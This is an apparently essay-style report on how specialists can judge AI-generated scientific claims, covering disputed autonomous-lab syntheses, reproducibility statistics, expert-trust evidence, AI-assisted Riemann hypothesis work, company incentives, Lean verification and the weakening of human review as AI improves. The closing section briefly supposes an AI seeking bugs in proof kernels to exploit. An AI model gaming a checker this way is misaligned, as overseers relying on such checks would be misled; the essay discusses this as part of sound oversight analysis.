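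An automated laboratory had reported making the compound, but the sample's diffraction pattern had no peak at 21.1°. Leeman and colleagues concluded that the laboratory had made a disordered mixture of magnesium and nickel oxides, which chemists have studied for many years. The peak positions also indicate the proportions of the two metals. The crystal structure of pure magnesium oxide repeats every 4.214 ångströms, and that of pure nickel oxide every 4.172. The sample's spacing of 4.203 is about a quarter of the way between them, as expected for one nickel atom to three of magnesium. The robot had therefore mixed the right ingredients in the right amounts but had not made the predicted compound.

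X-ray diffraction can't always distinguish an ordered arrangement of atoms from a disordered one. X-rays scatter from electrons, and iron and cobalt atoms have nearly the same number, 26 and 27. In two of Di Gianluca and colleagues' samples, the peaks that would reveal an ordered arrangement of iron and cobalt would have at most 0.04% of the strongest peak's intensity. Another laboratory could repeat that measurement perfectly and learn nothing about the order. It would need a different method, such as neutron diffraction, which easily distinguishes iron from cobalt because neutrons scatter from atomic nuclei.

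Most samples are also mixtures. In Rietveld refinement, software adjusts the proportions of candidate compounds until their combined pattern fits the measured one. In an example from *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?* (2026), a sample of a lithium compound used in battery research was estimated to be 91.4% the target compound by weight, with two impurities at 5.5% and 3.1%. The uncertainty was one or two percentage points, and a diffraction specialist checked the result against alternative explanations.

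A mixture of known compounds may fit the pattern just as well as the target, so a good fit doesn't prove the target was made. The simplest safeguard is to fit the pattern again without the target. *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025) does this for an oxide of yttrium, manganese and iron. Without the target, the fit was noticeably worse and several peaks were unexplained.

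### The A-Lab

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, November 2023) described the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California. Its robots mixed and heated powders and measured the products by X-ray diffraction. Software interpreted the patterns and changed the recipe if a synthesis failed. The team reported that in 17 days the A-Lab made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets, and two more with human help.

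Leeman and colleagues went through all 43. In seven of these, the target made up less than half of the product, which the A-Lab's own team classed as partial success. Leeman and colleagues found at least one problem with 35 of the other 36:

| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The fit is too poor to identify the product | 18 |
| The fitted structure is not the predicted one | 8 |
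| Nothing shows the predicted order, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| The compound is correctly identified but already reported | 3 |

They concluded that none of the 43 materials was new. Five belonged to the family of Naples yellow, a pigment whose variants the ancient Egyptians used. They also objected that the A-Lab counted a synthesis as successful if more than half of the product was the target compound, because chemists who claim a new compound normally try to make it pure. Chemical analysis of a mixture gives only its average composition.

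Leeman and colleagues re-analyzed the A-Lab's own patterns without remaking any of the compounds. They had to reconstruct the patterns from the published graphs, and they did not present their fits as definitive. The re-analysis showed that known compounds could explain the patterns, but it could not rule out that a few samples contained something new.

The A-Lab's team, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, replied in *Author Correction*, which *Nature* published on 19 January 2026 (date from *Generating is not discovering*, 2026). They acknowledged that readers had misunderstood the claim of novelty, and explained that they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The paper's title now has "inorganic" in place of "novel". The team also re-read the diffraction patterns by hand, confirming the platform's conclusion for 36 of 40 compounds and finding four inconclusive.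 Reviewers checked this work. The team dropped one more compound because it had been in the training data by mistake, so the count is now 36 of 57, or 63%. These are not the same 36 compounds that Leeman and colleagues examined.

The two groups still disagree about what counts as making the target. Di Gianluca and colleagues point out that the A-Lab's team accepts partly disordered versions of a predicted compound, whereas Leeman and colleagues regard these as different materials, most of them known. The 63% figure is somewhat encouraging for an engineer who wants to know whether robots can plan and run syntheses unattended, but a chemist looking for new materials will find no confirmed examples in the corrected paper.

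### GNoME's predicted crystals

On the day the A-Lab paper appeared, Google DeepMind published a paper on GNoME, an AI system that had predicted 2.2 million crystals, about 380,000 of them stable even when compared with one another. Amil Merchant and Ekin Dogus Cubuk co-wrote both papers, and the A-Lab team had cross-checked its targets against a DeepMind database.

In 2024 the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the GNoME list and, according to the summary in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), found little evidence of compounds that were novel, credible and useful all at once. Many of the listed compounds were minor variations on known ones, and thousands contained radioactive elements too scarce to be practical. Leeman and colleagues looked at a small part of the list and noticed the same neglect of disorder they had found in the A-Lab's targets.

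In GNoME's defence, other laboratories had independently made 736 of its predicted crystals. This is good evidence that the system can predict real compounds, but it doesn't give a success rate. The 736 are about 0.2% of the stable list, and almost nobody has tried to make the rest. Chemists had also chosen those 736 for their own reasons, probably because they expected them to form. The critique and the defence can both be right, since a list can contain hundreds of real compounds and still be a poor guide to which of the others are worth a month's work.

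The best way to find out is to take compounds from such a list and try to make them. Di Gianluca and colleagues did this with 34 compounds from three other databases, melting the elements together in an electric arc:

| Outcome | Compounds |
|---|---|
| An ordered compound of the target composition formed | 8 |
| A disordered version of the predicted compound formed | 10 |
| Another disordered solid formed | 1 |
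| The elements separated into several other compounds | 11 |
| The product could not be identified | 4 |

Three of the eight had been made before. One of them, a compound of yttrium, tin and copper, was in the main database of known crystals, but the Materials Project had labelled it "theoretical". The team found the earlier papers only in a later, more thorough search. GPT-5's Erdős solutions had likewise already been published, as Bloom had to point out. By the strictest standard, three of the 34 (9%) were new compounds, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 24%.

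The success rate varies greatly from one kind of compound to another. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite a group that made 15 of its 16 targets, all from one well-understood chemical family, and another that made none of its 15 sulphides and selenides. In their own data, three quick computer checks, including one for likely disorder, pick out 11 of the 34 targets. Eight of those formed, and none of the other 23 did. This is promising, but the checks were tested on the same results they were drawn from, which nearly always makes a filter look better than it is. They need a trial on new targets.

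### Contests in which nobody knows the answer

Biologists have tested prediction systems in this way since 1994. Every two years, the organisers of a contest called CASP collect proteins whose shapes laboratories are about to determine. They publish only the sequences of amino acids, the proteins' building blocks. Contestants submit predicted shapes, and the organisers compare these with the experimental results.

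In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 achieved a median score of 92.4 out of 100 in CASP, an assessment of protein structure prediction. CASP's organisers regard a score of about 90 as comparable with the accuracy of experiments. Biologists could accept the result without understanding the network because the answers could not have been in its training data and DeepMind could not choose which proteins to report. First Proof's organisers later gave mathematicians a similar test, using questions whose answers they had kept secret.

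The Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre has run blind tests of crystal structure prediction for small molecules since 1999. Contestants get a diagram of the molecule and must predict how copies of it pack together, which is difficult because many packings have almost the same energy. In the seventh test, published in 2024, many groups found the right packing for a small agricultural chemical, but few succeeded with the more complex targets. Two groups correctly predicted disorder, which nobody had done in a blind test before.

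A contest provides a base rate for the kind of target it includes, but those targets may be unrepresentative. Proteins without a fixed shape, for example, rarely have an experimental structure to compare a prediction with. A chemist with a single AI recipe still has to find out whether that recipe works.

### A journal that repeats every procedure

*Organic Syntheses* has checked procedures in this way since 1921. Before the journal publishes one, a member of its editorial board has it repeated in their own laboratory. *Instructions for Authors* (Danheiser, 2025) requires the checkers to complete every step successfully at least twice, at least once on exactly the authors' scale. Their yield should be no more than about 5% below the authors', and the journal prints the checkers' figures.

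Some procedures fail even under these conditions. *Reproducibility in Chemical Research* (Bergman and Danheiser, 2016) reports that the journal rejected 7.5% of submissions from 2010 to 2016 because an editor's laboratory could not get close enough to the reported results. *Solving Organic Chemistry's Oldest Problem* (Depth-First, 2013) quotes an earlier editorial that put the rate at 3–5%, and at about 12% for 1982–2005.

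These figures are probably much lower than the failure rate of ordinary published recipes, because the authors know that somebody will check their work. They must run the procedure at least twice themselves, they describe it in unusual detail, and the checkers ask them for advice when something goes wrong. However, most failures concern the yield or the proportion of by-products. Bergman and Danheiser write that chemists rarely fail completely to repeat a published result. The journal would reject a reaction that yields 50% instead of the reported 80%, but it might still be useful to someone who needs only a few milligrams.

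The editors can't do this for everything AI systems now propose. They generally refuse procedures in which any one reactant costs more than $500 per run, and they expect between 2 and 50 grams of product.

### How seldom anyone makes a material twice

Elsewhere in chemistry, whether anyone repeats an experiment is largely left to chance. The best figures are for metal–organic frameworks, which are porous crystals of metal clusters joined by organic molecules. They might be used to capture carbon dioxide. In *Does repeat synthesis in materials chemistry obey a power law?*, Agrawal, Han and colleagues counted how often other papers reported making a newly published framework again. The number of materials falls steeply as the number of repeats rises, except for a few "supermaterials" that many laboratories make.

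Repeated measurements are even rarer. Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology searched thousands of papers on these frameworks and found only nine materials with at least four independent studies, according to innovations-report's *One in 5 materials chemistry papers may be wrong, study suggests*. About one study in five gave results far outside the usual margin of error. That proportion is a rough guide at best because it comes from only nine materials, and these are likely to be popular ones that chemists know how to handle.

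*How Reproducible is the Synthesis of Zr–Porphyrin Metal–Organic Frameworks?* (Boström, Emmerling and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in which ten research groups received the same detailed instructions for making two frameworks, PCN-222 and PCN-224, and sent samples of their products to one laboratory for measurement. One of the ten PCN-222 samples was pure and had the right structure. Three of the PCN-224 samples were pure, but none had the ordered arrangement described in the original report.

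The original recipes may still have been correct. The lead laboratory had made pure samples with them before sending out the instructions, and small unnoticed differences, such as the humidity of the room, may change the product. But a chemist who had tried to make PCN-222 only once would probably have failed and might have blamed the report.

### What one repeat is worth

How much a repeat should change a chemist's mind depends, by Bayes' rule, on how often a right claim would pass the same test and how often a wrong one would. Suppose that 30% of an AI system's claims to have made a new compound are right. The percentages in the table are invented, except that the 10% for a delicate recipe matches the result for PCN-222:

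| Kind of repeat | Right claims that pass | Wrong claims that pass | Chance of being right after a pass | Chance of being right after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another laboratory, ordinary recipe | 70% | 5% | 86% | 12% |
| Another laboratory, delicate recipe | 10% | 5% | 46% | 29% |
| Same robot and software | 95% | 90% | 31% | 18% |

For the ordinary recipe, a successful repeat raises the chance that the claim is right from 30% to (0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7), or 86%. One outside repeat resolves most of the doubt, whether it succeeds or fails. For a delicate recipe, a failure lowers the chance only from 30% to 29%, because nearly everyone who tries it fails whether the claim is right or wrong.

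If a second laboratory fails to reproduce a synthesis, it should ask for some of the original sample and measure it. If it finds the claimed compound, the claim that the compound exists still holds, and only the recipe is in doubt. If it finds something else, the original team misread its own product, and further attempts to follow the recipe would waste time.

Repeating an experiment on the same robot is worth little because most of the likely mistakes would happen again. If the A-Lab had made its magnesium–nickel oxide a second time, it would have produced the same disordered mixture, and its software would have read the pattern in the same way. A repeat can still expose accidents, such as a contaminated crucible or a mislabelled vial. In slides for the National Academies, David Sholl of Georgia Tech grades replicates by how much of the work a second group does. In a bronze replicate, one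 group makes and measures a material twice. For silver, a second group also measures the first group's material, and for gold, the second group also makes the material.

A repeat by other people at the same company falls between bronze and gold. They may use different equipment, but they usually know which result their employer hopes for. Bergman and Danheiser describe an experiment in which the psychologist Robert Rosenthal told some researchers that their rats were good at mazes and others that theirs were bad. The rats had been assigned at random, yet the supposedly good ones did better. Bergman and Danheiser believe the same bias affects chemistry. They also report that editors at *Organic Letters* found evidence in 2–3% of manuscripts that somebody had removed peaks from a spectrum by hand.

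They advise research groups to have a colleague who is new to the work repeat a typical reaction using only the written instructions. If the recipe comes from an AI system, it would also help if that colleague didn't know which samples the system predicted would succeed.

### AI results of 2025 and 2026

Microsoft's MatterGen, a model first described in *MatterGen* (2023), generates crystals with requested properties. In January 2025 its developers reported that a partner laboratory in Shenzhen had made one of these crystals, the tantalum chromium oxide TaCr₂O₆. The developers had requested a stiffness of 200 gigapascals, and the measured stiffness was 169. This was roughly right, but the product was a disordered form of the predicted compound, and Di Gianluca and colleagues note that chemists had already made that form in 1971. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt argued in a 2025 preprint, cited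 in *SWORD* (2026), that the model had predicted a compound from its own training data.

In June 2026 OpenAI and the chemistry company Molecule.one announced an improvement to the Chan–Lam coupling, a reaction that medicinal chemists use to join carbon to nitrogen. The reaction works poorly with primary sulphonamides, which are found in many drugs. According to 听雨's *GPT发AI原创新成果了* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 generated and ranked thousands of research proposals, and scientists chose four from near the top. Molecule.one's AI system, Maria, then ran thousands of tiny reactions in an automated laboratory. The most successful proposal was to add TEMPO, a mild oxidant. The average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%, according to AI Brief's *OpenAI says GPT-5.4 helped improve a medicinal chemistry reaction* (2026).

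Chemists then repeated representative reactions by hand at ordinary laboratory scale, with and without the additive, R&D World reported. This was a useful check because a reaction in a few millionths of a litre can behave differently from one in a flask. Working by hand also made it unlikely that a fault in the automated equipment had caused the effect. But the chemists belonged to the project, and an average yield of 25% is still poor for many purposes.

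Molecule.one announced another result, with Google DeepMind, on 30 November. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* reports that Gemini 4 and Maria took 31 days to devise and test a one-pot process that turns common amines and aldehydes into carbon-linked frameworks for drugs. The two companies confirmed the process themselves, according to *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI*.

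A team from the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, Renmin University and Alibaba's research academy used an AI agent, ElementsClaw, to look for superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough. The agent screened 2.4 million crystals and picked out 68,000 candidates. *学者用AI预测超导材料，4种已合成并存在超导性* (赵, 2026) reports that the team made four of them and found that all four superconduct, the best below 6.5 kelvin (about −267 °C). The article doesn't give the number of failed attempts. All four contain rhenium and either zirconium or hafnium, and physicists already knew that a compound of rhenium and zirconium superconducts just below 7 kelvin. A chemist might therefore have expected these four to superconduct, and should not assume that the other candidates will do so at the same rate.

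The team also had the agent search the literature for earlier reports. The model's instructions, printed in *Agentic Fusion of Large Atomic and Language Models to Accelerate Superconductor Discovery* (2026), include a reminder that Nb₆Sn₂ in a database is the same compound as Nb₃Sn in a paper, since both have three niobium atoms for each tin atom. Searching only for Nb₆Sn₂ would make a well-known superconductor look new.

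| Result | Who tested it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| TaCr₂O₆, 2025 | A partner laboratory | Stiffness 15% below the request; the disordered form was already known |
| Chan–Lam coupling with TEMPO, June 2026 | The project's own chemists, by hand | Confirmed on representative reactions |
| One-pot process, November 2026 | The two companies behind it | Confirmed |
| Four superconductors, 2026 | The team that predicted them | All four superconduct |

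The 2026 results are probably real, since the teams made the substances and measured them. It is less certain how well they will work for other people, and some are harder to test than others. Testing the superconductors requires a furnace that can melt rhenium, at almost 3,200 °C, and equipment for measurements near absolute zero. TEMPO is a common reagent, so a medicinal chemist with a difficult sulphonamide can run the coupling side by side with and without it and learn within a day or two whether it helps with that molecule.

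## Judging the source by its reputation and incentives

Few people can melt rhenium or spend a month refereeing a paper outside their specialty. An expert who can't check a result directly has to rely on reputation signals, which are evidence about who produced the result or vouches for it rather than about the result itself. Hardwig called such reliance blind, but Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replied that it need not be. A driver resting in a parked car with closed eyes may believe a bystander's description of the passing traffic. If the driver then looks up and sees that the bystander is blindfolded, that belief loses its support, even though the driver has learned nothing about the cars that went by.

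### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman imagined a novice who hears two experts disagree and has no usable opinion on the subject. He listed five kinds of evidence that might help the novice choose between them. A specialist who can't reproduce an AI result is in a similar position, at least for that result.

| Evidence | With human experts | With an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | One expert answers every objection and the other can't | The system can produce an answer to any objection, right or wrong |
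| Agreement of other experts | Others reach the same view by their own routes | Copies of one model may repeat the same mistake |
| Appraisals by others | Degrees, posts and the opinions of senior colleagues | Test scores and the opinions of staff and invited experts |
| Interests and biases | One side pays the witness | The developer sells the system |
| Track record | Past predictions that anyone can now check | Past answers to problems that people can check |

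Arguments lose the most value as evidence of expertise when the source is an AI system. Goldman thought that an expert who rebuts every point probably knows more than a rival who rebuts none, even if the novice can't judge the rebuttals. But he was wary of quick, smooth answers, because a well-coached witness can give them too. An AI system gives such answers on every subject, so a specialist learns more by asking it for something testable, such as what a theorem implies in a case they have already worked out by hand.

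Goldman considered track record perhaps the best evidence of expertise. Only someone with an astronomer's knowledge can say now whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and check. Someone who is repeatedly right about such things must know something, and a novice can recognize this without understanding how they do it. An AI system can build a similar record on checkable problems, though it may not be as reliable on harder ones.

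One objection to the whole list is that using it well takes expertise. A novice can't easily tell a strong rebuttal from an empty one, or a demanding qualification from a worthless one. This is less of a problem for specialists, who can test a system on questions they have already settled and who know which colleagues read carefully.

### What a second opinion adds

If two readers accept a result, their agreement multiplies the odds that it is right by

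P(X accepts | right) / P(X accepts | wrong) × P(Y accepts | X accepts, right) / P(Y accepts | X accepts, wrong)

Suppose X accepts 90% of right results and 20% of wrong ones. X is then 4.5 times as likely to accept a result if it is right than if it is wrong. If Y believes whatever X believes, as in Goldman's example of a guru with slavish followers, Y's agreement is equally likely whether X is right or wrong, so it adds no evidence. The same is true if Y repeats only 40% of X's verdicts, as long as Y is no more likely to repeat the right ones.

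The table assumes that a colleague who already knows X's verdict agrees with 95% of the right results X accepted and 60% of the wrong ones:

| Who accepts the result | Odds multiplied by | Chance of being right, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | 4.5 | 82% |
| One reader and 1,000 people who repeat the verdict | 4.5 | 82% |
| One reader and a colleague who knows the verdict but reads critically | 7.1 | 88% |
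| Two equally good readers who work separately | 20 | 95% |

Counting how many people hold an opinion is misleading unless one knows how each of them formed it. Goldman would not side with creationists over evolutionary scientists even if the creationists outnumbered them. He says a second person can be at least partly independent of the first by reaching the conclusion through a separate route, such as another experiment, or by listening to the first person's reasons and looking for flaws that person missed.

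The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who often criticises AI companies, called the news of the Riemann hypothesis proof "truly, genuinely amazing" two days after the announcement, in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026). He is not a number theorist, and his opinion of the proof presumably rests on the same Lean checks as nearly everyone else's. Someone who already knows about those checks should hardly raise their confidence because Marcus agrees, even though acceptance from a frequent critic may seem especially weighty.

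### Who vouched for the zeta-zeros result

Until August 2026, mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the relevant zeros of the zeta function lie on the line that the Riemann hypothesis predicts. That month Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had raised the figure to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* explained that even 100% would not have proved the hypothesis, because a tiny share of the infinitely many zeros could still lie elsewhere.

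The work began when Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and all of them failed. Sumner told it to try again, and about 60 copies of Claude worked for a day and a half. They refereed one another's proofs, looked for counterexamples, searched 54 papers for earlier versions of the result and proved it again from scratch. Several people then examined the paper:

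| Who vouched for it | Who chose them | What they add |
|---|---|---|
| Other copies of Claude | Claude | They catch slips, but probably share blind spots |
| Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman | Their employer, Anthropic | Expert reading by people with a stake in the company |
| Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston | Apparently Anthropic | Outside knowledge of exactly this subject |
| James Maynard and Andrew Sutherland | Scientific American | Opinions on the result's importance |
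| Lean and comparator | Anyone can run them | Proof of the formal statement |

Anthropic thanked Conrey and Goldston for examining the paper "on short notice" but did not report what they concluded. The company is unlikely to have thanked them in the announcement if they had found a fatal error, so their involvement is some evidence that the paper is right. Goldston had co-written work that Claude's proof relies on, so he was well placed to notice if Claude had misused it, but less likely than a stranger to notice a mistake in the work itself.

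How much two experts' approval should count depends on how many experts the company asked. Suppose it shows a wrong proof to ten readers, each of whom independently has a 20% chance of accepting it, and names two who approve. At least two of the ten will approve about 62% of the time, so two approvals would multiply the odds that the proof is correct by only about 1.6, instead of the 20 in the table above. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this, but a company can easily rule it out by naming everyone it asked.

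Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told the magazine that the result seemed to provide the new idea the problem needed. He also praised Anthropic for avoiding hype and crediting earlier work. Because a journalist chose him, he is a better witness than an invited expert on whether the result is new and important. He did not tell the magazine that he had checked the proof. The Lean proof is much stronger evidence for the theorem than any of these opinions, provided somebody has read the formal statement.

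The bound is now obsolete, because Alpöge proved in November that all the zeros are on the line. This also confirms the August statement about 67.2% of them.

### Company authorship

Goldman cites a 1999 study of published economic analyses of new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the analyses sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. If the drugs were equally good and the nonprofit conclusions were all correct, about a third of the companies' favourable conclusions were wrong. Companies may have paid for studies of their more promising drugs, which would be an innocent explanation for part of the difference. Either way, an unfavourable report from a company is more convincing than a favourable one.

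OpenAI has a similar interest in its 722 October papers, which give "OpenAI" as the only author. Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow at the Université du Québec à Montréal, calls this authorship highly unusual in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He thinks OpenAI deliberately left out the mathematicians it employs to show off its product. He is more troubled that people treated the problems as solved on the day of release, before other mathematicians could check the solutions.

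The company's choice is defensible, because putting a mathematician's name on a proof that a model found could also mislead readers. Collas notes that OpenAI had declined to claim human authorship of its August results, in line with the Leiden Declaration, a statement by mathematicians about AI. But readers lack a named person who will answer for the argument, and OpenAI could provide one without calling them the author.

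A company also risks less of its reputation on each paper than a person does. An academic who publishes one false theorem may be known for it for years, whereas OpenAI withdrew three papers and still had 719 others. OpenAI's reputation is therefore better evidence about the collection as a whole than about any one paper.

Collas proposes four questions for any company that announces a result:

1. Is the complete argument public?
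2. Who chose the problem and its wording, and when?
3. What independent checks has anyone made?
4. Is there a named person whom others can question, and can they build on the result?

Collas adds that, for a formal proof, one should ask who wrote the formal statement and whether they finalized it before the model started. If one system wrote both the statement and the proof, a successful check mostly shows that the two are consistent.

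### The stock-market debut

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, according to a photo caption in Caixin's *证明黎曼猜想，是一场踩中IPO节点的意外吗* (2026). Alpöge announced his proof the next day, just after the market closed. Chu (2026) called the timing financially convenient in *We are materially and tactically in a bad position*. The Caixin piece argues that mathematical proofs are becoming the most cost-effective publicity for technology giants, compared with real-world problems, which are slow and expensive to solve.

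Maier reports that Alpöge addressed the timing in his note and called the cynical interpretation false. The denial alone is weak evidence, since he would probably have made it whether or not it was true. His timeline dates the final step to 16 November, three days before trading began. If Anthropic had wanted the proof to raise its share price at the debut, it would have done better to announce it beforehand. But the timeline doesn't rule out an attempt to support the price afterwards. Any such attempt failed. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Slumps Below IPO Price*, reported that the shares, first sold at $83, had fallen as low as $76 by the following Tuesday.

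The timing would be evidence against the proof only if companies were more likely to release wrong proofs than right ones just after a stock market debut. The opposite is more plausible here, because Anthropic had published code that outsiders could test within hours, and a false proof of the most famous problem in mathematics would have humiliated it in front of its new shareholders.

Incentives matter more for claims that nobody can check by repeating the work, such as how much of it the AI did. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge as writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He gives away credit as a mathematician by saying this, which makes it more believable, but as an Anthropic employee he is also advertising the company's product. Marcus emphasises Alpöge's guidance over several months and doubts that current AI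 could have found the proof alone. That view suits a long-standing critic of AI, so both accounts call for some caution. They are also compatible, since Alpöge says that he chose the starting point and Claude then went beyond him.

### Whether trusting Lean is an appeal to authority

Friedman's main argument applies even to results with complete Lean proofs. He believes such results, but he calls that belief "basically an appeal to authority". He doesn't claim to know that OpenAI's theorems are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

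Friedman starts from Descartes's advice to accept nothing without being entirely convinced of it. He admits that this is too strict for everyday life but thinks mathematics is one of the few subjects where people can manage it. He then turns to the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes proof as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who gives way only when compelled. He thinks Lean mechanises the sceptic's part, but that something is lost when no person plays it. For example, anyone who tries to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points soon sees why it can cross at most two. Trying to refute the claim produces understanding that a certificate doesn't.

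The usual reply is that anyone can rerun the check. On 22 November the astrophysicist Angela Collier posted a parody of Alpöge's announcement in which neither the author nor readers can check the proof because it has 250,000 pages. In *When science communicators spread misinformation*, the blogger sunshowers (2026) answered that the joke works only if the proof can't be checked, and it can. The page count refers to an unpublished prose draft, which Lean doesn't use. Alpöge's note gives the draft's length as more than 250,000 pages, while Landymore reported 60,000. Similarly, Hales says that people could in theory check a formal proof by hand and use computers only because there are so many steps.

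The reply is right but doesn't fully answer Friedman, because most people who believe the theorem have not run the check themselves. They rely on those who did, whom Williams (2026) describes as independent mathematicians in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Someone who does run the check still relies on the people who wrote the kernel. If fifty people run the same kernel on the same file, their agreement makes it very unlikely that somebody misreported the result or ran a tampered copy. But in Goldman's terms, the other forty-nine runs add little evidence about whether the kernel has a bug.

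Accepting a Lean check does involve trusting other people, but much less than accepting a professor's word does, because anyone with a suitable computer can expose a false report. Friedman's alternative, personal conviction about a proof, is less reliable than it sounds. Buzzard missed a false claim when he read an account of standard theory, and someone reading a long proof can make the same kind of mistake. Friedman has a good argument for studying proofs, but he gives much less reason to doubt a theorem after Lean has accepted it.

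Chu goes further than Friedman, saying that Lean certificates alone can't be trusted and that the real test is extensive peer review. But the record of refereeing suggests that referees catch fewer errors than kernels do.

### The AI's stated confidence

An AI system's "95% confident" label is useful evidence only if the system attaches it to a much larger share of its right results than of its wrong ones. Suppose it attaches the label to 90% of its right results and 60% of its wrong ones, and marks the rest as doubtful. The confident label then multiplies the odds that a result is right by 1.5, which raises an even chance to 60%. The doubtful label is much more informative, because it divides the odds by 4 and lowers an even chance to 20%.

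*Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of expert-level questions released in January 2025, required models to state their confidence in each answer. The leading models of the time got roughly one question in ten right or fewer, and their calibration errors were above 70 percentage points. These results exaggerate the problem, because the organisers kept only questions that earlier models had failed, and current models are far better. But they show that a model can state high confidence while getting almost every question wrong.

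A system can also express doubt by declining a problem, but the answers it does give may still be wrong. In First Proof, Siege declined five of the ten problems and got only three of the other five right. Mowshowitz gives an example of the opposite mistake. Asked for the probability that the Riemann hypothesis would be proved within a 40-day window, Claude answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated", but a proof arrived in that window. An event with a true probability of 0.05% still happens once in 2,000 times, and people shared this forecast because it failed, so it can't establish how well Claude is calibrated. Human forecasters had also expected no proof until about 2035. Claude later acknowledged that it should have treated the question as a hint that a proof might already exist.

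Stated confidence can also change without new evidence. In the zeta-zeros work, Claude at first doubted that it could make progress, and Sumner replied with messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself". Anthropic thinks this helped. The encouragement may well have made Claude try harder, but it contained no information about the zeta function. If encouragement can raise a system's stated confidence, that confidence partly reflects the user's attitude. A specialist can reduce this effect by asking for the estimate in a new session, without revealing which answer they hope for.

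### Signals that are costly to fake

A signal is useful if it costs a source much more to send when its result is wrong than when it is right:

| Signal | Cost if the result is wrong | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Complete code, data and logs | Anyone may find the error | Do they include the failed attempts? |
| A reward for finding errors | The reward, plus embarrassment | Who decides what counts as an error? |
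| Named reviewers | Their standing with colleagues | What did each one read, and who chose them? |
| A public retraction | A lasting admission of error | Had somebody else already exposed the mistake? |
| Unnamed experts | Almost nothing | Will any of them give a name? |
| "Checked in Lean", without the code | Little, until somebody asks for it | Where is the code? |
| Fluent prose or stated confidence | Nothing | |

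Anthropic's August release did well by this standard. The company published the paper, the Lean code and detailed transcripts, and disclosed the 650 failed ideas. But it did not say how many other problems it had tried.

A company that offers $100,000 for a fatal error in a proof expects to lose at most $1,000 if there is a 1% chance that the proof is wrong, but up to $50,000 if there is a 50% chance. A company that doubts its result therefore has a reason not to make the offer. The reward must be large enough to attract qualified readers, since an unclaimed prize is little evidence that the proof is correct if nobody has read it. Rewards can also attract junk. The maintainers of curl were receiving many junk security reports when they stopped paying for reports.

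OpenAI's withdrawal of three papers raised its known error rate, but it withdrew them within a day, which is a reason to expect that it will correct other mistakes. A company that has never retracted anything may have better papers, or it may have fewer readers and be less willing to admit a mistake. To find out which, a specialist can look for errors that outsiders have reported and check how the company responded.

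## When the AI is better than every available reviewer

A reviewer's approval is evidence for a result only if the reviewer would probably have noticed a mistake. Specialists could still read OpenAI's unit distance proof and improve on it. As AI systems get better, more of their remaining mistakes will be ones that no available specialist can see. Some checks will then be worthless, though others will work as well as they do now.

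### Which checks still work

Suppose an AI system drafts 1,000 proofs, 200 of them contain a fatal error, and the best available referee would catch 160 of the 200. If the system submits everything, a clean report lowers the chance of error from 20% to about 5%. Now suppose the system improves until it can find those 160 errors itself, and it discards those 160 proofs before submitting the rest. The referee receives 840 proofs, of which 40 are wrong, and passes them all. The submitted proofs are better than before, but the referee's report adds nothing because the referee can't see the remaining errors.

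A clean report multiplies the odds of error by 1 − *d*, where *d* is the share of this system's errors that the referee catches. Here *d* has fallen from 80% to zero, so the report leaves the odds unchanged. A referee weaker than the system can still help if the system makes mistakes that people notice easily. But a developer can train the system to stop making those mistakes, and then the referee no longer helps.

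Other checks depend much less on the reviewer's skill:

| Check | What a pass depends on | Effect of a much better AI |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying the factors of a number | Arithmetic | None |
| Running a formal proof through several kernels | The kernels have no bug in common | None, unless the AI looks for bugs to exploit |
| Reading the formal statement | A person who understands it | Small, if the statement is short |
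| Repeating a synthesis | Whether the compound forms, and whether chemists read the measurements correctly | Small |
| A referee's clean report | The share of errors the referee catches | Its value can fall to nothing |

A person can sometimes check a calculation that is too large for them to repeat. In the 1970s Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick test for the product of two matrices (square tables of numbers). The checker picks a random column of zeros and ones and multiplies it by the claimed product. The checker then multiplies the same column by the second original matrix, and the result by the first. If the claimed product is right, the two results always agree. If it is wrong, they agree at most half the time, so a wrong answer passes twenty tests less than once in a million. For matrices with a thousand rows, twenty tests take about 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for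 the ordinary method of computing the product. The checker needs no skill, and even a brilliant opponent cannot raise a wrong answer's chance of passing above these limits, because nobody can predict the random columns.

### Errors that an AI reader reports

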